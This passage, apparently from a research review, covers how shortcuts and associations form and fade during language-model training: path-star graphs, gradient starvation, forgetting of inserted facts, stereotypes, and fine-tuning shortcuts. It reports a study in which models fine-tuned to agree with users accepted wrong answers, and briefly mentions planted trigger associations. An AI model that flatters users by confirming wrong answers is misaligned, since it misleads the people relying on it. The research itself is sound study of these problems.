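As of December 2026, the slow start appears not to have been independently replicated, but other work confirms that attention sharpens early. *S³* (2026) reports that the entire drop in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia's average attention entropy happened within about the first 2 percent of training, or some 2,900 steps. The measurement used only ten passages of mathematical reasoning, and it can't show whether attention sharpened before the features attention relied on had settled.

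Raising the learning rate of queries and keys can help if it is done after warmup. Jinbo Wang and colleagues kept all learning rates equal during warmup, then multiplied the rate for queries and keys by eight. They also multiplied the rates for embeddings, feed-forward layers and the other attention matrices by four to ten. GPT-2 and LLaMA models then reached a given loss in roughly half the usual number of steps.

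Timing may explain why this result seems to contradict the case for slower attention. In their main experiments, Jinbo Wang and colleagues raised the rates after 1,000 steps and about 490 million tokens, nearly five times as many tokens as Zhu and colleagues had used when they ended the slow period. The lower layers may have been ready by then. Most of the gain also came from outside the attention layers. In a LLaMA model with 237 million parameters, raising the rates for embeddings and feed-forward layers lowered the final loss from 2.834 to 2.791, and raising them for all the attention matrices as well lowered it only to 2.784.

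Other researchers slow queries and keys to keep training stable. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, started from the way in which queries and keys combine. If Q and K are the queries and keys, and ΔQ and ΔK are their changes in one step, the scores change by approximately

(Q·ΔKᵀ + ΔQ·Kᵀ)/√d

where d is the number of entries in each query. Large keys amplify a change in the queries, and the reverse is also true. Anson and Aitchison therefore lowered each head's query learning rate as its key weights grew, and its key learning rate as its query weights grew. They did this in all layers and throughout training.

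In models with about a billion parameters, Anson and Aitchison's method allowed much higher learning rates for the rest of the network. At the lowest base rate they tested, it performed about as well as the alternatives, including a standard method that rescales queries and keys directly. The models followed the design of Qwen3, which has gated feed-forward layers, so Zhu and colleagues would predict a small benefit at low rates. The comparison is indirect because Anson and Aitchison did not single out the upper layers or the start of training.

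Changing only the keys can also soften attention. During training, keys usually start to vary along fewer directions, a change associated with sharper attention. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026), preventing this narrowing softened attention, and forcing it sharpened attention. Given the entropy penalty results, however, softer attention alone is not a good reason to expect a better model.

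Gating limits how far the original finding applies to current models. LLaMA, Qwen3 and recent OLMo models all have gated feed-forward layers, which may prevent most of the problem. If gating protects larger models as it did the 270-million-parameter one, early sharpening may do more lasting harm in the older, ungated models that researchers usually study, such as GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, than in the newer ones that people use.

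## Shortcuts that remove the training signal for the right rule

Training can correct a shortcut by using the errors it causes, but a shortcut that predicts almost all the training data correctly causes very few. The clearest example is a path-finding task in which language models predict nearly every token of the answer with a simple lookup and never learn to choose the first step.

### How much signal a good shortcut leaves

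The gradient on the right token's logit is its predicted probability minus 1. The size of this gradient is 0.99 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, and 0.01 when the probability is 99 percent. Confident mistakes therefore produce the strongest corrections at the output, though *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (2025) points out that the gradient can still shrink before it reaches earlier layers.

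Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. A shortcut adds a to the logit difference when it is right and subtracts a when it is wrong. The right rule always adds b. If the shortcut is much easier to learn, a rises while b is still close to zero, until the model's confidence in the shortcut equals its accuracy, q. The average size of the gradient on b is then

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The first term comes from examples the shortcut gets right and the second from those it gets wrong.

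| Accuracy of the shortcut | Average gradient on b | Share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet learned | 0.5 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 100% | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

Half of the remaining signal comes from examples that contradict the shortcut, however rare they are. These examples keep raising b until it exceeds a, and they also start to lower a. If no example contradicts the shortcut, b does not have to exceed a, and more data of the same kind does not change that.

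In ordinary text, learning word pairs seldom removes the training signal for a better rule. Many words can follow "is", so a model that has learned their frequencies perfectly still makes large errors, which a better rule can reduce.

### Gradient starvation

The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a general account of networks trained with cross-entropy. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other.

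They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly so that a straight line just separated the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was almost zero, but the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

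For the formal definition, let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that strengthening one feature reduces the network's final use of a weaker one when the two overlap slightly across examples. The proof covers very wide networks trained on two classes with a small penalty on large weights. They also proposed penalizing large logits instead, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again.

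Starvation can also help, because it keeps a network from fitting weak features that are only noise. It does harm when the strong feature no longer predicts the right answer in new data.

Zhao and Du apply the term to transformers, but their argument explains only why a model learns semantic relations slowly, not how learning one relation could prevent it from learning another. They approximate the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function and assume that the loss curves much more steeply along syntactic directions than along semantic ones, so the syntactic part dominates the gradient. But under plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, progress in one of these directions does not affect progress in another.

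### Teacher forcing on path-star graphs

The path-finding task comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). A path-star graph has a start node with several separate arms leading from it. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write the path from start to goal. Node numbers are random, so the model can't memorize them.

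Suppose that one arm runs 5 → 2 → 8 → 6 and the other 5 → 9 → 3 → 1. With 6 as the goal, the input might be

3 1 | 5 2 | 8 6 | 9 3 | 2 8 | 5 9 / 5 6 =

and the right answer is 5 2 8 6. During training, the model predicts each token of this answer from the input and the true earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes most of the answer easy.

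| Next token | Answer so far | What a simple lookup gives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | The start, copied from the question |
| 2 | 5 | 2 or 9, because two edges begin with 5 |
| 8 | 5 2 | 8, because only one edge begins with 2 |
| 6 | 5 2 8 | 6, because only one edge begins with 8 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The lookup brings the loss on tokens 8 and 6 close to zero, but the loss on token 2 stays at log 2, or 0.69, because the model can only guess between the arms.

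So the model still gets a gradient at the first node, where the error with two arms is 0.5. But it has lost the help it could have gotten from learning to predict the other nodes. Without the revealed 2, the model would have to find the node just before the goal to predict 8, and take one more backward step to predict 2. It would then learn parts of the right method from the later nodes, but with the 2 revealed, it learns from them only to follow the next edge.

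The first node is hard to learn by itself because the model must chain several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup usually ruins the result. Improving a single step therefore hardly lowers the loss. If each of l steps could be any of |C| operations, there are |C|ˡ combinations to search, or 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the search shrinks to about |C| if the model tends to repeat the same operation at every step, and this task requires only such repetition. The argument explains why learning could be slow, but does not prove that learning must fail here.

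### Tests of the lookup explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives results in percent for GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. Path length is the number of nodes from start to goal.

| Arms, path length | Chance | Standard training | Follows a random first node | Trained on first node only | Reversed answers | No revealed answer |
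|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2, 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10, 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Models given standard training never scored clearly above chance. A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch and a Mamba model did no better, scoring 49.8 and 48.5 percent on the smallest graphs. They trained for up to 500 passes through the data, so they probably didn't fail because training stopped too early. Weak gradients from sharp attention can't be the general explanation either, because Mamba does not use attention.

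To test whether the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbor of the start as the first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, even though it often led away from the goal. On graphs with 20 arms, the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

When the answers ran from goal to start, the smaller models also scored above 96 percent on graphs with up to ten arms. Only one edge leads back from each node, so the lookup gives the right answer at every step. In the original order, the lookup is still correct for the later nodes, but it does harm because those nodes then can't help the model learn the first one.

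The last column shows results from training in which a dummy token replaced every revealed node of the answer, so the model had to predict the whole path from the question. GPT-2 Large then solved four of the six graph shapes tested, including one with two arms and a path length of 10. It learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if it worked backward from the goal. But this training was hard, and the model trained from scratch succeeded only on the smallest graphs, while Mamba succeeded on none.

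In the test with only the first node, the model had no later nodes to fit, so the lookup could not lower its training loss, but it still performed at chance. The first node was therefore already too hard to learn without help. The lookup leaves the model with that problem, rather than preventing it from solving one it could otherwise have solved.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. It learned in fewer steps when the digits were not revealed, and in the fewest when it wrote the sum backward. Standard training still made progress on addition, so any similar shortcut there mainly delays learning rather than preventing it.

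### Changing the data and keeping next-token prediction

Other researchers have since trained models to solve path-star graphs while keeping both teacher forcing and next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, first confirmed the failure with 2 million training graphs and 11 runs for each number of arms, none of which succeeded. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of this type can represent the solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

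The first partial successes came from an encoder-decoder model, which can relate each part of the question to the parts before and after it before writing the answer. Frydenlund trained it on each graph with different goals, to show the model that the answer depends on the goal. On graphs with three arms, 3 of 11 runs succeeded with one extra goal per graph and 5 of 11 with two. Standard decoder-only models still failed when the edges were in random order.

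In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several changes that worked for small decoder-only models:

- During training, the question names a random node on the right arm instead of always naming its end.
- The training graphs have arms of different lengths.
- The model trains on branching trees and takes the test on path-star graphs.
- Training hides or replaces some of the true earlier nodes in the answer.

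The first two changes work even though the edge lookup still fits the later nodes perfectly, so blocking the shortcut is not necessary. Frydenlund argues that all four changes work because they give the model easier versions of the same problem. For example, if the question names a node two steps from the start, finding the first node takes one backward lookup. The model can then build up to longer chains.

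These methods worked only on small graphs and became less reliable as the number or length of the arms grew. Their success also depended on the rest of the setup. When Frydenlund returned to a fixed training set, a larger range of node numbers, and a question placed after the graph, naming a random node on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Showing the model part of the later path before it must choose the first node also helps. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added later nodes, enclosed by two marker tokens, to the training answers. In the example above, the answer could become 5, an opening marker, 8, a closing marker, and then 2 8 6. The model can find 8 with one backward lookup from the goal, then 2 with one backward lookup from 8. They trained on a mix of modified and unmodified answers with the usual loss, except that the model did not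 have to predict the opening marker.

On graphs with a path length of five, accuracy rose to 100 percent from 50 percent with 2 arms, 20 percent with 5 arms and 5 percent with 20 arms. The finished models reached this accuracy without writing the extra nodes. On graphs with two arms and a path length of ten, they remained near 50 percent when they answered directly, but the best version reached 91 percent when it first wrote a later part of the path as a subgoal.

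The simplest change is to compute the loss on more of the same text. Earlier experiments trained models only on the answer, since the graph consists of random numbers. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, also trained the model to predict the tokens that describe the graph, much as ordinary language-model training covers a whole document. With up to 50 million different examples, accuracy exceeded 95 percent for most graph shapes, while models trained only on the answer failed with the same number of examples.

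Trainin and colleagues do not know exactly why this helps, but they suggest that predicting the graph forces the model to represent its structure. With graph prediction, accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The first jump came when a diffusion model, which can fill in the answer in any order, solved the whole task by looking up single edges backward from the goal. Trainin and colleagues infer that the standard model also learned single-edge lookups at that point and later combined them into longer chains. If so, these lookups helped the model reach the solution in this setup, although they had left little training signal for the right rule in the other.

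### Training models to predict further ahead

Another remedy is to change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs predict tokens further ahead during training, though the finished model still writes one token at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this with standard training on graphs with two arms and a path length of five. Standard training stayed at 50 percent accuracy with every amount of data tested. Predicting one extra token gave 100 percent accuracy with 500,000 examples.

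An extra output for the second node can't use the edge lookup in the usual way, because the first node has not yet appeared. To test whether this explained the whole benefit of multi-token prediction, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, in which the path branches at every step and the lookup never determines the next node. Standard training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

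The improvement in standard training supports the view that the lookup had been absorbing useful training signal. It also fits Frydenlund's explanation, because choices close to the goal need fewer backward lookups and are therefore easier versions of the first choice.

Huang and colleagues explain the remaining advantage with a simplified two-layer transformer and a path of three nodes. The question ends with the goal followed by the start. To find the middle node, the first layer must copy the goal from the previous position, and the second must find the edge that contains the goal. At first, the second layer attends equally to all positions. The middle node is never at the position just before the start, so the gradient shifts the first layer's attention away from that position. An extra output that predicts the goal directly from the first layer corrects this, because the goal is always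 just before the start.

They proved that standard training initially moves this model in the wrong direction. Their argument does not involve the edge lookup. This effect resembles the delay in the Markov-chain tasks, where the first layer got a useful gradient only after the second had begun to learn. However, the proof holds several of the model's weights fixed, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary models to learn three-node paths easily.

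Multi-token prediction also helped on other problems that require planning before the first token. On a logic task that involves finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with standard training to 87.5 percent when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) fed the model's internal state back into the model for several steps before it chose a token, and trained each step to match a later token. This improved results on mazes and Sudoku.

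### More data and different data

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that even unlimited data would not remove the edge lookup, because it correctly predicts the later nodes of every new graph. Frydenlund's 2025 experiments support this. Standard models still failed after 100 million newly generated examples, even on graphs with only nine nodes, so overfitting to a small training set can't explain the failure.

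The early preference for "any man" in the Chinese grammar study reversed as the model processed more text, which contained evidence against it. Additional path-star answers, however, contain no evidence against the lookup, and each has only one hard token from which the model can learn the right method. More data helped Trainin and colleagues only after they had also changed what the model had to predict.

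No one knows how often ordinary text creates this problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to explain a plot twist from the events before it without learning to plan the twist, but they did not test this. Frydenlund doubts that the failure extends to complex tasks, because small changes to the data made path-star graphs learnable. Natural text also mixes short and long versions of many problems, and that kind of variety helped in those experiments.

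## What happens to an association when the data stop supporting it

The edge lookup in the path-finding task survived because every new training example was consistent with it. Other associations lose their support partway through training, when the text that taught them stops appearing. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly such associations fade in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted invented facts into the training data of OLMo models and tracked the models' knowledge of those facts step by step.

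### How quickly invented facts fade

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. They resumed training from saved checkpoints and added 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times verbatim, and 40 ten times in different wordings. The repeats came 100 steps apart. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

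For each passage, they tested 15 sentences with missing endings. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine several facts. The log-probability of the right ending, ℓ, rose after each exposure, peaked within 50 steps and then fell. The share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak is

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

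where "before" is the last step before the first exposure. R fell by about the same amount each time t grew tenfold:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula they fitted is logarithmic. In a long enough run, a logarithmic decline reaches zero instead of only approaching it as a power law does.

For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, with identical repeats and test sentences copied from the passages, a is 0.25. The fitted line reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, so R(t) ≈ 0.25 · log₁₀(25,000/t).

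| Steps since the last peak | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 1,500 (about the end of the measurements) | 31% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 0% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but another experiment gives a rough check on them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained an OLMo model of the same size on benchmark questions, showing it each question four times. This raised its accuracy on those questions by 17 percentage points, but 87 percent of that gain was gone after 25,000 further steps. The extrapolations seem about right, although accuracy and log-probability need not fall together.

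Identical repeats raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain usually faded faster. In the example above, *a* was 0.25 for identical repeats and 0.21 for paraphrases, and the two groups had reached similar levels by the end of the run. However, one checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model forgot paraphrases slightly faster.

Chang and colleagues also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. The model was then projected to forget the facts completely after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion, which is 37 times sooner. They conclude that large batches help models retain facts. But most of this difference arises because a smaller batch needs 16 times as many steps to cover the same text. Measured in steps, the projected forgetting came only 2.3 times sooner, so it depended more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text.

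The learning rate also affects forgetting. The checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens forgot identical repeats more slowly than the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared when all the checkpoints trained at the same learning rate.

These results suggest that a model can build up knowledge of a fact only if the fact recurs before the previous gain has faded. Common word pairs easily meet this condition. At the frequencies assumed earlier for the Patrick example, "is about" would occur roughly 270 times in every full-size OLMo batch, so the association would never have time to fade.

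### Weight decay and repeated exposure

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing else changed the weights, the share of an old update that remained after n steps would be

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

where λ is the strength of the decay. With the learning rate from the OLMo example (η = 0.000237) and a λ of 0.1, a common choice, 55 percent would remain after 25,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than weight decay alone would predict, presumably because new updates also interfere with old ones.

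By one estimate, many large models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training. This forgetting applies to particular texts, but the model keeps relearning the word-pair statistics in them because those also occur in all the later texts.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates this balance with 10,000 separate memories. Each memory moves a fifth of the way toward full strength when its pattern appears, and all of them shrink by 1.5 percent after every 32 updates. If a pattern appears in a share p of the updates, its average strength should settle near

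p / (p + 0.0023)

A pattern that appears in one out of 10 updates settles at 98 percent of full strength, while one that appears in one out of 10,000 settles at 4 percent. Once a pattern stops appearing, the memory of it halves in strength about every 1,500 updates. The invented facts faded quickly at first and then much more slowly, so forgetting in a real model probably combines fast and slow processes.

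### When the exposure happened

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments within a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. At nine points in the run, they replaced a whole batch with new text of the same kind. The loss on that text was lowest about 25 steps later, then rose to match the loss of a model that had never trained on it.

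The effects of heavy repetition lasted longer. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions early in the run and tested the model about 150 billion tokens later. Questions that had appeared 144 times still had a statistically detectable effect, as did those that had appeared 4 times, but not those that had appeared 12 or 36 times. They attribute this uneven pattern to differences between the groups of questions. In the earlier study, Bordt and colleagues had concluded that a model with 124 million parameters could forget even questions it had been trained on 144 times.

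In another of the ten experiments, an algorithm adjusted the training data so that the model's knowledge of four invented texts would follow a steadily rising target. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability of the right answers and changed the number of paraphrases in the upcoming data. It kept inserting between about 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps, and the finished model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. Because the target kept rising, the experiment doesn't show how much text would have kept the knowledge at a constant level.

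A change in loss after an exposure may also reflect other changes in the model. To isolate the effect of exposure, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran mid-training, the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, with 0.135 percent of the tokens replaced. They matched documents in pairs and inserted one from each pair at random. The other document showed how much the model's predictions would have changed without the exposure.

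The model's loss on scientific papers it had never processed fell by 0.042 per token, probably because it had trained on similar papers. Training on a paper directly lowered the loss by only a further 0.023. After subtracting such general changes, Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect. On average, 89 percent of the effect present at the end of mid-training remained after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

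For trigger associations that researchers planted deliberately, a 2025 study found that the effect faded only slowly, roughly logarithmically, under clean training.

### Losing a continuation while the context remains

When the Mars passages stop, Zorgon no longer appears in the training data. No gradient acts directly on what the model learned about Zorgon, so that knowledge fades only because the weights change for other reasons.

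Forgetting works differently when a context keeps occurring but a particular word no longer follows it. Each occurrence of the context then lowers the missing word's logit in proportion to the word's current probability. In a table with one logit per word pair, a small probability p₀ falls approximately as

p(t) = p₀ / (1 + η · P(i) · p₀ · t)

where P(i) is the frequency of the context word i. Each halving of the probability takes twice as long as the one before. The model soon stops writing the word, but training never pushes its logit down very far.

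In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal representations change as quickly as its output. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every hidden symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms (six per symbol in the main experiment). They then continued training on text that used only three of the six.

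At first, the model used the deleted expansions about half the time, but it soon almost stopped producing them. To test whether it could still interpret them, Luo and colleagues took a text with allowed expansions, replaced one with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions. The vectors remained nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, the model also predicted allowed continuations almost perfectly after contexts full of deleted expansions. Both abilities eventually deteriorated.

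The two kinds of forgetting depended differently on the learning rate, η. The time until the model stopped producing deleted expansions was proportional to 1/η, while the time until its representations changed was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues explain the second result by random drift. After t steps in the same direction, a weight moves by about ηt, but random steps partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed to move a weight a given distance when the steps share a direction, and quadruples it when they are random.

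Weight decay made the representations change sooner. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the change. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between output and representations in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

As with the suppression of name copying, the model's output didn't show what the model had retained internally. But here it retained the ability to interpret the deleted expansions, which is useful and doesn't necessarily include any tendency to write them. A misleading preference for one word over another might fade at a different rate.

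### Sequences that return without new exposure

Forgotten text sometimes reappears in a model's output. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied sequences that the language models Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had processed only once, excluding simple, repetitive text. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original.

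In Pythia, the average number of edits showed no clear trend between steps 10,000 and 43,000. It would have risen if later training steadily erased these sequences. The model's recall of individual sequences improved about as often as it got worse, and some sequences it could not reproduce at step 10,000 reappeared within the next 10,000 steps.

Duan and colleagues then added a little random noise to every weight of the step-10,000 model. They repeated this 200 times for each sequence and kept the best continuation. The noise recovered many of the sequences that later reappeared on their own, but not sequences that the model had never reproduced or had not yet processed. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not reliably recover them. The sequences that returned also had a lower loss than the others while they seemed forgotten, so the model was giving them some extra probability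 even though another continuation was more likely.

However, a model can reproduce a text without having memorized that particular text. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed 1,000 sequences from their training data, including software licenses and other standard wording that an OLMo 2 model had reproduced exactly. A model trained without them still completed more than 60 percent word for word. Duan and colleagues' examples include a website disclaimer and an automatic chat-room message, kinds of text that often recur with small changes.

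The researchers repeated their analysis after removing every sequence that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training example. Shorter or reworded matches could still have taught the model some of the missing text. A stricter control would use sequences that the model had never processed but a later checkpoint could nevertheless reproduce. If noise also recovered those sequences, that would be evidence of predictable wording more than of hidden memory.

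### Relearning speed as a test of retention

Relearning can reveal what a test score misses. Suppose two models perform equally badly on German, but only one of them once learned it. Both then train on the same German data with the same settings. If no useful trace of German were left in the first model's weights, it should learn no faster than the second. A faster start means that its weights still contain something that helps. Psychologists call this effect savings, and Hermann Ebbinghaus described it in human memory in the nineteenth century. It can be expressed as

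savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn without earlier exposure)

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used this test on models that turn recorded speech into text. The experiment imitates children who lose their first language after an international adoption. A model was trained on German for 8,400 steps, then on French alone. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent with shuffled audio, which carries no useful information. The model eventually became as good at French as one trained only on French.

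When German returned to the training data, the model with early German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model. Learning any earlier language might have helped, so Plantinga and colleagues also tested models that had switched from English to French. The model with early German still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than the models with early English, so most of the advantage was specific to German.

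Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so the trace did not survive merely because later updates were too small to erase it. Most of it was in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. Swapping these layers between the two models reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping higher layers did.

The initial loss of German may look more complete than it was, because accuracy was measured by connecting the changing sound-processing layers to the original German text-writing layers. A change in the internal format could therefore lower accuracy even if much of the information survived.

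Savings show that something useful remained, but not necessarily the original association. In these models, what remained seems to be mainly basic sound features rather than German words. Researchers could apply the same test to a misleading word pair by training a model on text without the pair until the preference disappeared, restoring the pair, and comparing the model with one that had never encountered it. They would also need a control that had learned and lost a different pair of similar frequency.

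### Stereotypes, which the data keep supporting

Ordinary text supports social stereotypes throughout training. A stereotype may help a model predict what people write about a group but mislead it about an individual member. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for bias with pairs of sentences that differ in the trait they assign to a group, such as "lazy" or "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

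In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8 percent of pretraining. It then stayed roughly stable through the remaining 1.8 million steps and through mid-training and post-training. By comparison, within 1,500 steps the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost about 70 percent of what it had gained from the repeated Mars passages.

To test whether word statistics could explain the scores, Yahia and colleagues measured how often a group and a trait occur together in a sample of the training text, relative to chance:

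PMI = log [P(group, trait) / (P(group) · P(trait))]

They subtracted the value for the opposite trait and compared the result with the model's preferences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation at the start of training, but there was a significant one from step 2,000 onward. It rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, like the bias scores.

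Changing the training text shifted the scores without removing the bias. On one of the two tests, models trained on two different text collections scored 61.0 and 61.9 percent, and a model trained on a mixture of the two scored 63.5 percent. Overall scores also varied little across ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. But on the other test, the runs differed by up to 19.4 percentage points for stereotypes about physical appearance, so individual associations can vary widely even when the average is stable.

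The correlation with word statistics suggests that continued exposure maintains the stereotypes, but Yahia and colleagues did not test this directly by removing the relevant word pairs partway through training. The stereotypes' stability during post-training is weaker evidence for this explanation, because Banaei and colleagues found that post-training also preserved most of the effect of documents that had stopped appearing.

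## Shortcuts in fine-tuning and in current models

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller set of selected examples, and the selection can create shortcuts that ordinary text would not. Researchers can study these shortcuts more directly than those from pretraining, because they can plant a shortcut in the data or search the whole dataset for the source of an existing one.

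### The "ambiance" experiment

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted a shortcut in restaurant reviews with ratings from 0 to 4. They kept only the positive reviews that mention "ambiance" and the negative reviews that do not, so a model can tell good reviews from bad ones in the filtered set by looking for that word.

They first fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on filtered reviews and their true ratings (2,019 reviews in the standard setup). In a second training phase, they applied one of seven methods of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly when the sampling or the prompt changes. Five of the methods fine-tune the model on ratings it generated. The other two train it to respond the same way to a prompt with a misleading cue and one without.

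The test used 4,279 reviews that break the pattern, so following the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. After the first phase, the models gave the answer the shortcut predicts on an average of 40.3 percent of these reviews. Some of these errors may have had other causes. The table shows how the second phase changed the rate.

| Training target in the second phase | Runs in which the rate fell | Average change in percentage points |
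|---|---|---|
| Most probable of three answers | 9 of 27 | +2.2 |
| Best of three answers, chosen by a ranking model | 16 of 25 | −3.9 |
| Answers that agree across formats | 10 of 27 | +2.5 |
| Answers the model has revised | 14 of 27 | +0.1 |
| Answers with the model's own score attached | 17 of 27 | −2.7 |
| Same output with and without a misleading cue | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |
| Same internal vectors with and without a misleading cue | 6 of 20 | +9.5 |

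Overall, the second phase neither weakened nor strengthened the shortcut. The rate fell in 86 of 173 runs, and none of the seven methods had a statistically significant effect. Individual runs did change, with standard deviations of about 8 to 12 points for the five self-labeling methods. The two largest averages are hard to interpret because the models that produced them scored only 26 and 28 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25 percent.

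A short calculation suggests why training on a model's own ratings has so little effect on average. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, the average gradient from randomly sampled answers is

Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Choosing among the samples or revising them can push the model in some direction, but none of the five methods compares its ratings with the true ones. The reviews in this phase also appear to come from the other half of the filtered set, where the shortcut is right anyway.

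The counts in the table include ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, but the averages do not. The rate fell in nine of those runs, and the average change across all ten was a drop of 25.5 points. Model size may explain this, but Africa and Mani used one random seed for each of two models, so the ten runs probably started from only two fine-tuned models. The rate fell in 77 of the other 163 runs.

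The entrenchment in the study's title mainly concerns another shortcut, agreeing with the user. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 math problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the response confirmed it. Always agreeing fits all these examples, and afterward the models accepted wrong answers 77.6 percent of the time on average. Consistency training lowered that rate in only 43 of 174 runs. It raised the rate by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the version already trained to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that agreement is easier to reinforce because it takes much the same form in every answer.

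### The phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3

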